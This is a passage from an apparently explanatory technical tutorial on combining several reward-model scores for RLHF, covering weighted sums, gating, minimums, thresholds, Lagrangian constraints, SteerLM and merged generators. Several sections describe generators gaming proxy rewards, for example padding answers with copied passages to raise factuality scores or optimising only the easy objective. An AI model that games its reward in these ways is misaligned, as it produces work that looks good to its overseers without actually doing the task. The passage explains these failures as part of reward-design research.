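| Mistral-7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |
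| Mistral-7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 79.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

With learned weights for the attributes, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.0%, just above the 88.8% of the HelpSteer2 model ten times its size.

The joint models in these comparisons had more data than the models they beat because they learned from preferences as well as ratings. A smaller experiment removed that advantage by deriving the preferences from the ratings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, joint training raised the attribute head's accuracy from 51.3% to 56.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% on UltraFeedback. The gain of about six points must come from the second loss, but both models remained close to the 50% expected from guessing.

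## Combining attribute scores into one reward

PPO, GRPO and best-of-n all need one number per response, so attribute scores must first be combined by a rule called a scalarization. This rule sets how much of one quality the generator can give up to gain another. Two developers with the same attribute scores can therefore end up with very different generators if they use different scalarizations.

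Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4. Response B scores 4, 2 and 4, so it is more helpful but less correct and more verbose.

| Rule | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × helpfulness + 0.5 × correctness | 3.5 | 3.0 | A |
| 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.2 × correctness + 0.1 × verbosity | 3.0 | 3.6 | B |
| Lower of helpfulness and correctness | 3 | 2 | A |
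| Lowest of all three scores | 1 | 2 | B |
| Correctness, plus helpfulness if correctness is at least 3 | 7 | 2 | A |

B wins under the second rule mainly because helpfulness counts for so much, and under the fourth because A is short.

### Fixed weights

The most common rule is a weighted sum of the $K$ attribute scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The weights determine how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness, one extra point of helpfulness makes up for losing 3.5 points of correctness, which is most of the scale. Weights can also be negative. The 70B HelpSteer2 model uses 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and −0.4 for verbosity. If A and B tied on coherence and complexity, these weights would give A 4.75 and B 2.6.

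An attribute's influence on the combined reward depends on its weight, how much its score varies between responses, and how strongly it correlates with the other scores. A score that hardly varies has little effect on the ranking of responses, whatever its weight. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 vary about half as much as helpfulness ratings, so equal weights would give helpfulness about twice the influence, unless training normalises each score first. Correlated scores give more influence to the quality they share, because their weights add up. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly the same measurement, so giving each a weight of 0.5 is close to giving a single quality a weight of 1.

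Raising a weight may also fail to improve the attribute. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report that when one objective is much easier than the others, the generator often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. For example, if every sampled answer to a hard maths problem is wrong, the answers tie on correctness and may differ only in length. Multiplying the weight on correctness by ten leaves them tied, so the update can only teach the generator to be brief. Liu and colleagues found that a large enough difference in weights can sometimes compensate for the difference in difficulty.

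### Why no weights select a balanced response

Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weights rank the balanced response first, even though neither of the others beats it on both objectives. On a graph with one axis per objective, the balanced response lies below the straight line joining the other two, and a weighted sum can never rank such a point first.

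Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants, because reinforcement learning maximises an average over many responses. A generator that writes the first response half the time and the second half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than 0.4. But each user sees only one response, and it fails one objective completely. If the objectives are helpfulness and safety, half the users get a useless answer and the other half get a dangerous one.

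An average score is a reasonable target only if a good response to one user can make up for a bad response to another. That may be true of brevity, but it is hard to defend for dangerous advice or false medical claims.

With the KL penalty, the generator still produces some balanced responses. For a reward $R$, the best generator gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference model produces all three responses equally often, equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$ reduce the balanced one from 33% of responses to 16%. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce it further.

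### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights also can't adapt to the prompt. Safety should count heavily for a question about poisons but hardly at all for one about algebra. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang and colleagues address this with a gating network, a small network that reads the prompt and sets the weights. They call the underlying reward model ArmoRM, for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model.

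ArmoRM predicts 19 attributes. Five come from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback and five from a dataset that rates code on qualities such as readability and style. One is a safety label, and the other three are overall quality scores from other datasets. Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different raters had followed different instructions. No response has all 19 ratings, so the training loss skips the missing ones.

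The backbone is an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B. It stays frozen, so the researchers could fit the 19 outputs with ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

#### Removing the correlation with verbosity

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity. The gating weights cannot be negative, so any mixture of these scores would also reward length. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

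$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose each $\lambda_k$ so that the adjusted score has a rank correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If $\lambda$ for helpfulness is 0.5, response A's helpfulness falls from 3 to 2.5 and B's from 4 to 2, so A now scores higher.

The correction treats all of the correlation between length and score as bias, but longer answers are sometimes more helpful because they contain more information. It also removes the correlation only on average, and only for UltraFeedback's responses. Once a generator starts training, its responses may show a different relationship between length and score. Even on UltraFeedback, a correlation could reappear in the combined reward because the weights change from prompt to prompt.

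#### Training the gating network

The final reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted scores:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x) = 1$$

The gating network takes the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, passes it through three layers of 1,024 units and outputs the weights $g_k(x)$, so the weights don't depend on the response. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets, while the parameters of the backbone and the 19 outputs stay fixed.

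Because the scores run from 0 to 1, the gap between two responses is usually tiny. A gap of 0.02 would imply a probability of only 0.505 that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The loss therefore multiplies the gap by a learned factor that starts at 100, which raises this probability to 0.88. Training took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

#### What the gating network adds

To measure the effect of gating, Wang and colleagues also learned a single set of weights for all prompts. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on RewardBench, along with that of the original backbone:

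| Category | Bradley–Terry backbone | ArmoRM, learned fixed weights | ArmoRM, gating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 65.1% | 62.3% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 92.5% | 97.3% |
| Prior sets | 74.9% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Overall | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.0% |

These overall scores include RewardBench's "prior sets", older test data that counts half as much as each of the other categories. The HelpSteer2 results given earlier exclude the prior sets, so they are not comparable with these scores. Without the prior sets, ArmoRM scores 90.8%, which Dorka's quantile model slightly exceeded.

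ArmoRM scores 4.1 points higher with gating than with fixed weights. Both versions have the same backbone, 19 scores and verbosity correction, and learned their weights in the same setup, but only the gated version can change its weights with the prompt. This comparison is fairer than the one between ArmoRM and its own backbone, which mixes several changes. ArmoRM beats the backbone by 5.4 points, but it also learned from hundreds of thousands of ratings and about a million preference pairs, and any model might have improved with so much extra data.

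Nearly all of the gain comes from Chat Hard (up 14.5 points) and Reasoning (up 4.8), while accuracy on ordinary chat falls by 2.5 points. With fixed weights, the 19 scores beat the backbone's single score by only 1.3 points and did worse on Chat Hard. Reweighting the scores for each prompt therefore seems to have helped much more than having several of them. Some of the benefit may also come from the gating network's size, since it has millions of parameters and the fixed version has 19 weights. Wang and colleagues did not train a generator on either version in this comparison.

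The weights are also harder to interpret than the attribute names suggest. In a code example published with the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues print the three coefficients largest in magnitude for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". They are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. The verbosity coefficient is negative because of the verbosity correction, but the largest coefficient is for code complexity even though the prompt has nothing to do with code. The gating network learned weights that predicted preferences, so a score's name may be a poor guide to what it contributes on an unrelated prompt.

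### The minimum

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective pay for a low score on another, whether or not the weights depend on the prompt. The minimum rule prevents this by using only the lowest score:

$$R(x,y) = \min_k r_k(x,y)$$

Taking the minimum of the attribute scores gives the three responses from the earlier example rewards of 0, 0 and 0.4, so the balanced response scores highest. The minimum has to be taken for each response before averaging across responses. A generator that alternates between the two extreme responses has average attribute scores of (0.5, 0.5), and the minimum of those averages is 0.5 even though every response scores 0 on one attribute.

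Averages and minimums are two members of one family, the power means. For two scores $a$ and $b$,

$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean $\sqrt{ab}$, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Lower values of $p$ penalise imbalance more. In the example, the balanced response ranks first for any $p$ below about 0.76, so a developer can favour balance without using the minimum.

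Taking the minimum ignores improvements in any score except the lowest. A response that scores (2, 4) gets the same reward as one that scores (2, 2), so sampled responses often tie. The rule also requires the scores to be on comparable scales. If a model rates correctness strictly and helpfulness generously, correctness will nearly always be the minimum and helpfulness will have almost no effect on the reward. The minimum makes no sense for attributes like verbosity, where a higher score is not better, which is why the shorter response A lost when the minimum covered all three scores.

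In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) combined scores by taking their minimum in two kinds of dialogue, emotional support and haggling over a price. They sampled eight replies for each turn of a conversation, and Llama 3.1 8B scored each reply from 0 to 1 for progress on the task and for emotional quality. The reply with the highest minimum became the preferred response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response, with ties broken by the sum of the two scores. They dropped pairs whose minimums differed by less than 0.25, then trained the generator on the rest with DPO.

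On 406 held-out turns of emotional support, training raised the average minimum to 0.64, from 0.37 for a generator that had only learned to imitate human replies. The task score rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and the emotional score from 0.47 to 0.71. On 103 turns of haggling, where the researchers started from a prompted 27-billion-parameter model, the minimum rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

These results do not show that using the minimum caused the gains, because Tu and colleagues compared their generators with the models they started from, but not with a generator trained on the same replies ranked by the sum. Choosing the best of eight replies and training on the result would probably raise both scores under either rule. The same judge selected the training pairs and graded the final generators, so some of the gain may reflect its preferences. It also rated the trained generator above the human supporters,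 which is a reason to be cautious about its ratings.

The gain also depended on the starting model. In full conversations with a simulated partner, the advantage in haggling shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns, because the starting model was already fairly balanced. In emotional support, the advantage over the imitation-trained generator lasted for all ten turns, but the trained generator's two scores ended up further apart on average (0.239 against 0.196) because the imitation-trained generator's scores had both collapsed.

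### Thresholds and conditional credit

Sometimes one quality matters more only up to a point. A response has to be safe enough, and after that the developer would like it to be as helpful as possible. Meta's rule for Llama 2 switches between two reward models, with safety score $R_s$ and helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

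Meta tagged prompts that were likely to draw unsafe responses. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. The rule would score the other unsafe responses purely on helpfulness if the prompt was untagged. Helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on a tagged prompt, so a flat refusal can score as well as a careful answer.

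Replacing one score with another also creates a jump at the threshold. If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and its safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.16, its reward jumps from 0.14 to 0.9. For a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05, the same improvement in safety cuts the reward from 0.14 to 0.05. Meta standardised the combined scores before training, which changes the size of these jumps but not their direction.

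Conditional credit avoids that reversal by adding a secondary reward and never replacing the main one. Liu and colleagues write the secondary reward as

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the threshold that the harder reward must reach. If brevity counts only when an answer is correct, a short wrong answer earns no more than a long wrong one, and the generator cannot collect easy reward by giving up on the problem. Liu and colleagues report that this did more for the prioritised objective than simply raising its weight. Once the condition was in place, adjusting the weights also had a more predictable effect. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a smoother version, in which the secondary reward multiplies the main one.

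A condition on the secondary reward is only as reliable as the score it depends on. A verifier that compares a maths answer with the known solution works well. A correctness score learned from ratings is less reliable, since a persuasive false answer may pass and then receive the secondary reward as well.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, recommends making the reward depend on correctness once a generator starts to exploit a reward with several parts. On tasks that the generator almost never gets right, however, this also withholds the secondary reward from nearly every sample, leaving hardly any reward to learn from.

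### Adding log-sigmoid rewards

A hard threshold ignores how far a response falls short. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a gradual alternative for Bradley–Terry reward models. They compare each response with a reference response that is good enough, and combine the rewards as

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

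Here $r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference's score for attribute $k$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on that attribute. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If the judgements on different attributes are independent, that product is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on every attribute.

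Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two attributes, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Relative to the reference, the raw Bradley–Terry rewards are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first response and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Each pair adds up to about 4.4, so a plain sum treats the responses as equal. However, the first response has a 0.81 probability of being good on both attributes, and the second has a 0.45 probability. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the transformed rewards multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 1.8.

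The transformation also limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising a response's probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 2.3 to the raw reward, enough to make the response ten times as likely. After the transformation, the same improvement makes it only 1.01 times as likely at the same KL coefficient. This should reduce reward hacking, because a reward model can rarely tell such good responses apart reliably.

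The researchers tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small PaLM 2 model as the generator. A separate, larger reward model scored the responses, and a response won if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. At every KL distance they compared, the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum they found. It also did better under best-of-n, where the selected responses stay close to the starting model and there is less room for reward hacking. This suggests that part of the benefit came from balancing the objectives. The test somewhat favours the new rule, since it counts what the rule aims for and the scoring model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models used for fine-tuning.

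The choice of reference replaces the choice of weights. If an attribute's reference is low, the model beats it easily, so that attribute's reward soon levels off and training concentrates on the others. For helpfulness alone, the researchers used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than leaving the scores untransformed, as one would expect, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero.

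The size of the scores also affects how strongly the rule favours balance. With references of 0.5, it still ranks the (1, 0) response above the (0.4, 0.4) one, because the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line over such a small range. If all the scores and references were ten times larger, the rule would strongly favour the balanced response.

Another weakness is that the rule assumes the scores are independent, although ratings of different attributes often share errors. If two scores reflect the same quality, and a response has a 0.7 probability of being good on it, the rule counts the same uncertainty twice and gives 0.49 instead of 0.7.

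### Constraints with Lagrange multipliers

The developer can also set a requirement and let training find the weight that meets it. The method in *Safe RLHF* learns a reward $r$ from helpfulness comparisons and a cost $c$ from harmlessness comparisons. It then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

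where $\tau$ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The usual way to solve such a problem is to give the constraint a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and train the generator on $r - \lambda c$. After each update, the multiplier changes too:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - \tau)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of recent responses and $\eta$ is a step size. If the limit is 0, the average cost is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 and the reward penalizes harmful responses more heavily. When the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. The reward is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the weight changes with the generator's behaviour. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a version that uses both fixed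 weights, for objectives that the developer is willing to trade off, and multipliers, for those that must meet a limit.

Responses A and B show why the multiplier can be unstable. Suppose the generator can write only these two, and the developer wants the highest helpfulness with an average correctness of at least 3. A reward of helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times correctness gives A $3 + 4\lambda$ and B $4 + 2\lambda$. The generator should always write B when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, which makes correctness too low, and always write A when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, which makes correctness higher than necessary. The best solution is an even mix, with average helpfulness of 3.5 and average correctness of 3, but the multiplier can keep swinging past 0.5, the value that allows this mix. The KL penalty reduces these swings by keeping the generator from switching completely between A and B.

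In that solution, half the responses still have a correctness of only 2. A limit on the average allows individual failures, just as a weighted sum does. If 99 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the last has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within a limit of 0. Later methods replace the limit on the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the generator is safe, and RAD compares whole distributions of cost.

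Constraints can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured overlap with the wording of a human reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used the average of several other automatic text metrics as the measure of true quality. Training on either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it. They call the turning point a proxy point. Its location changed when they considered both rewards together, because the rewards were correlated.

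Moskovitz and colleagues' best method keeps the generator as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its proxy point. The multipliers can be negative here, so the method pushes down any reward that overshoots. It outperformed PPO with fixed weights, even though they gave PPO ten runs to find good weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Thresholds 10% too low limited final quality, and thresholds 10% too high brought back over-optimisation.

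Finding those thresholds requires some access to the true measure of quality, which in practice means paying for human judgements during training. The researchers were able to search for thresholds within a single run, but they tested this with only two rewards and a small model, and they used automatic measures instead of human judgements.

The multipliers also react slowly. Moskovitz and colleagues kept them between −1 and 1 with a tanh function, which flattens near both limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this left the multipliers high for too long after the generator had met its constraints. It clips them at −1 and 1 instead.

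## Fine-tuning a generator with several scores

A single score for a whole response doesn't show which part of a long answer went wrong, and it fixes the balance between objectives before training starts. Rewarding individual sentences addresses the first problem. To keep the balance adjustable, researchers either write the desired scores into the generator's prompt or train a separate generator for each reward and merge the generators. Developers can also use several scores to build or adjust preference pairs, which avoids reinforcement learning.

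### Placing rewards where the errors occur

In standard RLHF, the reward arrives at the last token of the response. If one sentence in ten is false, nothing in the reward points to that sentence, and training can only find it by comparing many responses. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, spread the reward over the text instead. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, has a separate reward model for each type of error. Each model scores segments of a suitable length, such as sentences, and the score goes to the last token of the segment. Token $t$ therefore receives

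$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Reward model $k$ divides the response into $L_k$ segments and gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x,y,j)$, which is weighted by $w_k$. The segment's last token is at position $T_j^k$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied at each token.

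Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The generator first outputs the false claim that it takes longer, then the correct statement that water boils at a lower temperature there. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, the first sentence receives $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ and the second $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. The complete answer receives another 0.3 at the end.

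PPO credits a token with the rewards that come at or after it. If we ignore discounting and the KL penalty, each token in the false sentence gets a credit of 0.9 and each token in the true one gets 1.1. If the whole 0.9 arrived at the end, the tokens in both sentences would get the same credit.

#### Reducing toxicity

The first experiment had only one objective, so it tested only the placement of the reward. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the text after each sentence, and the reward for a sentence was the drop in toxicity since the previous one. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the single reward for the whole text.

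| Generator | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest score among four continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicted the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Sentence rewards lowered toxicity more than a single reward did, took fewer training steps and hardly affected fluency. Perspective scored the text in both training and testing, so human readers might see a smaller improvement, but the generator trained on a single reward had the same advantage. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, and the benefit might differ for longer texts.

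#### Answering questions with three reward models

The second experiment combined three rewards. Wu and colleagues built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ambiguous factual questions, each with passages containing the information needed to answer it. It has 3,853 training questions, 500 for development and 948 for testing. They fine-tuned the language model T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in its answers. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained an error, so the researchers trained their models on whole segments:

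| Reward model | Segment | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (also repetition and incoherence) | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole response | A score learned from comparisons | 70.9% of pairs |

The same workers also chose between whole answers, which took about as long, roughly six minutes per question. A reward model trained on those choices predicted only 57.2% of them correctly. Specific errors seem easier to learn than overall preference, at least with fewer than 3,000 training questions.

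The factuality model takes the supplied passages and the answer as input, and it counts a claim as an error if the passages contradict it or don't support it. This gives it evidence that HelpSteer2's annotators often lacked. But it can only check claims against passages that someone has already found, which is much easier than checking an arbitrary claim. Its mistakes often involved sentences that heavily reworded a passage.

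The researchers then trained T5-large with PPO on either the preference reward or the three separate rewards. The table shows the share of segments that the reward models judged free of errors, and the average completeness score:

| Generator | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 human answers | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Fine-tuned on all the human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
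| PPO on the preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| PPO on three rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The last generator was trained on these scores, so its lead on them is unsurprising. The human evaluation on 200 test questions is better evidence. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors in its answers than in any other generator's. They judged its answers more complete than the preference-trained generator's in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. Preference training increased irrelevance and repetition, while training on three rewards barely changed either.

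On overall quality, the crowdworkers preferred the generator trained on three rewards in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the preference-trained one in 24.5% (49 wins). This difference could easily be due to chance.

#### How the rewards compete

Wu and colleagues found that the reward models competed with one another. During training, the relevance reward rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness did the opposite. An answer with more background information is usually more complete but contains more that the question didn't ask for. Changing only the relevance weight moved the generator along this trade-off:

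| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

The factuality score rose by ten points even though its weight stayed at 0.5. The longer answers drew more on the passages, and a sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to count as factual. More than 80% of the factual errors people marked were in sentences that answered the question directly. A generator can therefore raise its share of correct sentences by adding safe background material, without getting the answer right more often.

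Removing a reward had stronger effects. Without the relevance model, the average answer length on the development questions rose from 102 to 179, as the generator copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality model, the generator answered directly without using the passages and made up facts. Its factuality score fell to 64.0%, below the 73.5% it had before PPO.

The three reward models added only about 1% to training time because they were small. Designing them takes more effort, since a developer has to define the errors and segments for each new task. Changing the balance between their scores also requires another training run.

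### Writing the desired scores into the prompt

A generator can instead learn what responses with different scores look like, so that users choose the scores later. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, proposed this as a simpler alternative to RLHF. The training has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict attribute ratings, using the Open Assistant dataset of conversations rated by volunteers. The attributes include quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9.
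2. Use this model to label other datasets that have no such ratings.
3. Fine-tune the generator to reproduce each response, given the prompt and the response's scores.
4. Ask the new generator for responses of the highest quality, score what it writes, and fine-tune it again on those responses with the scores they actually received.

The loss in the third step is the ordinary one for imitating text, except that the list of scores $v$ is part of the input:

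$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Bad responses are useful here because the generator learns them as examples of low scores. Training on an existing dataset is also much simpler than PPO because it needs no critic or sampling.

Wang and colleagues tested SteerLM on Llama 2 70B with the first HelpSteer dataset. They dropped the fourth step because it helped very little. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, the generator scored 7.54. Fine-tuning on the same responses without scores gave 6.29. PPO on Anthropic's comparisons gave 7.21 and took five times as much computation, and the best DPO run gave 6.98. Human volunteers preferred SteerLM's answers to the PPO model's in 62.9% of comparisons.

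Much of this lead came from the HelpSteer ratings. With only Open Assistant's attributes, SteerLM scored 6.90, below PPO and about level with DPO. SteerLM clearly improved on plain fine-tuning, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes better use of the same ratings than reinforcement learning would.

The amount of control also varied by attribute. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters, but raising the requested complexity moved the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

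#### SteerLM 2.0

The original training never checks whether a response has the scores that the prompt requested. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced alongside HelpSteer2, adds this check. It starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid a,x) \propto P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The ideal generator writes response $y$ more often when an ordinary fine-tuned model has a high probability $P(y\mid x)$ of writing it and when the response has a high probability $P(a\mid x,y)$ of having the requested scores $a$. The reward model predicts a single value for each attribute, so the researchers convert each prediction to a probability distribution. They rescale the predicted score $r$ to between 0 and 1 and use a beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$, which peaks near $r$.

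The existing SteerLM generator, $Q'$, then writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response $y_i$ gets a target weight and a current weight:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}, \qquad b_i = \frac{Q_\phi(y_i\mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}$$

Here $Q_\phi$ is the generator in training, which starts as a copy of $Q'$. Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for $Q'$ sampling some responses more often than others. Each set of weights is scaled to add up to 1. Training then makes a response more probable if its target weight is above its current weight, and less probable if it is below.

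Suppose three samples are equally likely under both the ordinary model and $Q'$, and their probabilities of having the requested scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The target weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the current weights each start at 0.33. Training raises the first sample's weight, lowers the second's slightly and lowers the third's by more.

Two rounds of this raised the MT Bench score of a Llama 3 70B generator from 8.17 to 8.28. The researchers always requested the same scores (4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity), so the result reflects the quality of the responses, not how well users can steer them.

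#### Asking for a direction

A user can also request scores that no response could have. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and almost no verbosity. SteerLM's training data contains no such response, so its output may be unpredictable. In the paper's method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), the user instead specifies a direction $v$, a list of weights whose squares add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum $v^\top r(x,y)$, and for any direction, some available response has the highest reward.

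For example, suppose one summary scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another scores 60 and 35. With $v = (1, 0)$, the rewards are 70 and 60, so the first summary ranks higher. With $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, the rewards are 20 and 27, so the second, less verbose summary ranks higher.

In each round of training, DPA samples five directions for every prompt. The generator writes 16 responses for each direction, and the reward model's scores, weighted by that direction, are summed to select the best one. The generator then learns to reproduce that response when the direction appears in its prompt. Because no generator can follow directions at the start, a SteerLM model writes the first round's responses. The researchers ran four rounds on Mistral-7B, each taking about 60 GPU hours. They sampled only directions that gave verbosity a zero or negative weight.

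When scored with the researchers' own reward model, the generator offered better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or a model trained with DPO from the same starting point. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. The researchers suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences, which would mean some of the measured gain was specific to the reward model.

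DPA uses a weighted sum, so it can also pass over balanced responses. Its users could not ask specifically for more truthfulness, because the helpfulness score averaged truthfulness, honesty, instruction-following and helpfulness.

### Merging separately trained generators

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, leave the choice of weights until after reinforcement learning. They make one copy of a fine-tuned generator for each reward and train each copy on its own reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

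$$\phi = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\phi_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i = 1$$

The result is a single generator of the original size, so running it takes no more compute. A developer can try many values of $\lambda$ on a validation set without further training.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks normally produces a useless network, but it can work here because all copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. A simplified case shows why the average may do better than expected. Suppose a generator has one parameter, $\phi$, and the two rewards are $1-\phi^2$ and $1-(\phi-1)^2$. The specialists end up at 0 and 1, and each scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. The midpoint, 0.5, scores 0.75 on both and maximizes their equally weighted sum. Rame and colleagues prove that a similar result holds approximately for quadratic rewards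 under certain conditions, but they treat it as a hypothesis to test for real language models.

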